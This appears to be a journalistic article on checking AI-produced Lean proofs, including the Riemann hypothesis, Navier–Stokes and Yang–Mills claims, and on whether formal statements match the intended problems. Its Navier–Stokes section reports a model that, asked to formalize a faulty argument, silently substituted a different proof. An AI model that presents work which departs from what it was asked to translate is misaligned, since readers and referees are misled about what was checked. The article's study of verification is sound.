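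A Lean file can also state the right theorem using definitions that few people have checked. Finite simple groups are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Their classification theorem states that each one belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of this theorem in 2026. Its statement takes a few lines but relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. Mathlib, the library that experts maintain, still lacks most of the sporadic groups, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked Tau Ceti's versions of them carefully.

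He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is evidence against some mistakes. If one definition describes the wrong group, the real sporadic group is missing from the list, so the theorem is false and has no valid proof. But if a mistake makes one entry so broad that it covers every simple group, the theorem is true but almost trivial, and a proof of it is no evidence that the definitions are right. Known facts could help rule this out. For example, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so somebody could have Lean prove that Tau Ceti's version has 7,920 too.

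The Riemann hypothesis is much easier to check in this respect. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when the real part of s is greater than 1, and which extends to every other complex number except 1. The function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every s at which the function is zero has real part 1/2. Mathlib had contained this statement for years before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit one. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

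```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The condition `s ≠ 1` is needed because Lean assigns the function a value at 1, where the function is undefined. A reader also has to know what `riemannZeta` refers to. Mathlib has proofs that this function equals the sum above wherever the real part of s exceeds 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so a reader can identify it from those two theorems without studying the definition.

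According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland tested the Lean statement in another way, by trying to derive from it other claims known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If the statement were too weak, some of those derivations should fail.

### Does the code compile?

A few hundred lines of Lean compile in moments, but a very large proof can be hard to compile. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so its truth wasn't in question, and the statement is short enough to read. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. He ran it in a sandbox, since unread code could in theory delete his files, and his computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen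 it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, where the proof compiled.

Buzzard's confirmation therefore depended on hardware that Anthropic supplied. More people with large machines can remedy this weakness, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that there was no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code. The code had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people had compiled it within a day and produced the same export file, which contains the finished proof in a plain format, so they had all checked the same proof.

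*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes one of these builds, which Rubinstein ran with Claude Code on servers at the University of Waterloo. Anthropic's software therefore helped to check Anthropic's proof, but Rubinstein published his scripts and a log, and several other people reached the same result on their own machines.

### Does it prove that statement, and is the proof valid?

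To check that nothing in the 17 million lines had changed what the theorem means, members of the Lean community wrote a separate file that states only the Riemann hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two tools, comparator and con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

Rubinstein found that the proof depends only on Lean's three usual axioms. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files, and nanoda accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the main results rest. Sutherland got the same result with nanoda in about 28 minutes and with con-leche in about three. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Claude's output is statistical while Lean's kernel applies fixed rules, so using one program to check the other's work is less circular than it may look.

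After the soundness bugs of the summer, agreement between ordinary checkers might not have satisfied everyone. But con-leche and another checker, con-ron, also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem. Like the proof that Carneiro is attempting for lean4lean, it still depends on a working compiler and computer, and it assumes that set theory is consistent, as nearly all of modern mathematics does. All the checkers worked from the export file, so a program hidden in the Lean source couldn't interfere with them.

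The joint statement certifies only the original Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's code contains five main theorems, some of which cover a broader family of functions (the generalized Riemann hypothesis). The evidence for those comes from Rubinstein, Sutherland and others who checked all five.

Business Standard reports that Alpöge wrote on X on 23 November that the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". He also explained that his claim to have a 250,000-page version had been a joke. Neither remark affects the result of the check, because the kernel requires only that each step the theorem depends on is correct, however much useless material the proof contains.

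Much of the code did turn out to be unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines, and also produced a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. The five statements are identical to the originals. Rubinstein ran the short edition through six checkers in five hours, and all of them accepted it. He couldn't use comparator's sandbox on his servers, but Sutherland's runs inside a sandbox had the same result.

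Four days later Axiom announced an extension to zeta functions of other number systems. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, an independent check found that the code compiles but relies on three axioms beyond Lean's usual ones. These axioms stand for published theorems, and someone still has to confirm that they match.

### Navier–Stokes: a valid proof that differs from the paper

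The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the equations give it infinite speed at some point. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that a smooth flow can blow up, and published a long paper with Lean code.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, accepts that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. It argues that the code doesn't verify the paper, because the two contain different arguments. A small example from the article shows how this can happen. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof with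 the right factors. A version of such a proof is:

```lean
theorem nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have factors : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [factors]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

Lean can accept a proof of a true theorem even when the argument the model was supposed to translate is wrong. Requiring a model to revise the file until Lean accepts it encourages the model to replace a wrong step, or a correct one that is awkward to formalize.

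In OpenAI's case the researchers document two differences. The simpler one is in Lemma 8.6, which solves an equation for a function that repeats in two directions. To bound the first m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, and the Lean code uses m + 5. The proof splits the input into waves, each with a frequency k:

- Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|.
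- Taking m derivatives can enlarge it by a further |k|^m.
- If the input has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its wave at frequency k has a size of at most about 1/|k|^(m+4).

Their product is 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the sum of 1/|k|^p over all frequencies is finite when p > 2, so the total is finite and the paper's bound seems right. The Lean code uses an extra derivative and gets 1/|k|⁴, which also has a finite sum. It proves a weaker lemma that is still strong enough for the theorem.

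The other, more substantial difference is in how the two proofs bound a term that involves pressure, which is a step in showing that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper cites a published theorem for part of this step. The Lean proof takes a different route that needs only an easier special case of the theorem, and its bound contains an additional quantity. Neither bound obviously implies the other. The model may have changed the route because Lean doesn't accept citations, so it would have had to prove the published theorem from scratch.

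The researchers do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. They looked closely at two places, with help from GPT-6 Astra, and expect there are more. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

That reply is plausible, and it is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But it doesn't help a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in other work, because Lean has checked a weaker version of the lemma. A referee still needs to check the paper's version.

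### Does an impossibility theorem apply to one readable statement?

The same article also contains a theorem about translation in general, which it describes as "harder than any computational problem". The theorem starts from a definition that may not define anything. Take a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, and let n be the least natural number for which a certain equation involving it has no solution. Then let r = 1/(n + 1). A textbook might remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, which is obvious if r exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, neither n nor r exists, and the article argues that a faithful translator should then refuse to translate the remark.

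Lean won't necessarily notice. Here is their example, slightly simplified, with the equation x + y = n:

```lean
noncomputable def n₀ : ℕ := sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (n₀ + 1)
theorem remark : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

`sInf` gives the least member of a set of natural numbers. Every n is the sum of n and 0, so this set is empty, and Lean defines `sInf` of an empty set as 0. In Lean, r is therefore 1 and the theorem is accepted, although the English statement doesn't define a number.

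The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with at least nine unknowns besides n, whether there is an n for which the equation has no solution. This is because for any computer program, there is a polynomial equation that has a solution for n exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. So asking whether the equation has no solution for some n amounts to asking whether the program runs forever on some input. Even a device that could always tell whether a program stops on a given input wouldn't be enough, because it might have to test infinitely many inputs. With more complicated definitions, the problem is too hard for any fixed number of such devices.

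The mathematics is sound, as far as the printed proof shows, but it has little bearing on a single statement that experts can read. It shows that no single method works for every definition, which doesn't make any particular definition hard. In the example with x + y = n, anyone can see that the set is empty. Mathematicians settled long ago where the zeta function is defined, and Mathlib contains the proof.

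The theorem also assumes that a translator must always either translate faithfully or declare that translation is impossible. It doesn't apply to a translator that may say "I can't tell", as FOL-Proof does when it abstains, or to one that writes the missing condition into the statement ("if there is such an n, then …"). Lean can express that condition without anyone knowing whether n exists, just as it can state the Riemann hypothesis without a proof. People are in the same position as machines, since no mathematician has a method that works for every polynomial either.

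The differences in the Navier–Stokes proof arose because the model found another argument, not because a definition in the paper was ambiguous, so the theorem doesn't explain them either. The empty-set example is more useful as a practical warning. Whenever a formalization refers to "the least" or "the unique" object of some kind, it's worth having Lean prove that the object exists.

### The problem that mathematicians meant

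Experts may still feel that a Lean proof misses the point even if it is valid and its statement matches the official problem. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, an external force acts on the fluid. The official problem description, from 2000, permits this in its option C, but most specialists wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without an external force. A blow-up without a force would also satisfy option C, because the force may be zero, but a blow-up with a force doesn't settle the harder question.

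Howlett (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians posted a proof on 18 September that OpenAI's method can't work without the force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told him that the official problem is settled but the main one is not. Diego Córdoba, who had helped develop the approach, defended using a force in general, since every real fluid is subject to one. But OpenAI's proof needs a very contrived force, unlike any in nature. Comparing the Lean statement with the official text would not have revealed this disagreement, because the two match.

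A similar dispute followed OpenAI's announcement on 26 October that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. The company withheld the 1,147-page written proof while a committee of five physicists considered it, and the committee later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, argues that the code establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official problem explicitly excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties. If that is right, the announcement overstated the result, and a reader could discover this only by comparing the Lean statement with the official problem.

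### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis. If Alpöge's proof is valid, all of them now hold without that assumption. Using them doesn't require understanding his argument, so a Lean check is enough for that purpose.

An explanation gives the reader more than a Lean check does. The factors (x − 1)² and (x + 1) in the earlier example show why the expression can't be negative: a square is never negative, and x + 1 isn't negative when x is at least −1. They also show where the expression equals zero and suggest how to handle similar expressions. Lean would accept a proof by brute calculation too, but the reader would learn from it only that the theorem is true.

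Mathematicians usually value famous problems for the ideas their solutions bring. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that Terence Tao said in a lecture on 9 October that "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now harming the field's long-term health. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge acknowledged he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

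People have begun to work out how his proof goes. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three parts. The first is a long argument about the arithmetic of certain symmetric objects, which gives an upper bound on sums over prime numbers and contains nearly all the difficulty. The second shows that if the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line with real part 1/2, those sums would exceed the bound, so there is no such zero. The third then uses a known symmetry of the function to rule out zeros to the left. Lean has also checked the second and third parts separately, with the upper bound as an explicit assumption, so a reader can study them without the first.

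Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini, tries to explain that part in ordinary mathematical language, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Other AI-assisted accounts run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages, and as of 30 November no independent person had reviewed either in full. These texts can go wrong in the same way as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, because Lean has checked only the code, and an explanation could contain a false step that the code never uses.

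Shorter code gives readers less to get through, but it doesn't solve this problem. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says that in his own research he lets a model formalize a paper when he wants to confirm quickly that a theorem is correct, but he thinks that people who formalize a proof themselves gain perhaps the deepest understanding of it. After about ten hours of classes, he could check the formalizations of his own papers, but he already knew what those papers meant.

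The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. As of December 2026, no journal had published a complete readable account, and the institute hadn't decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" that somebody had solved the problem but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.
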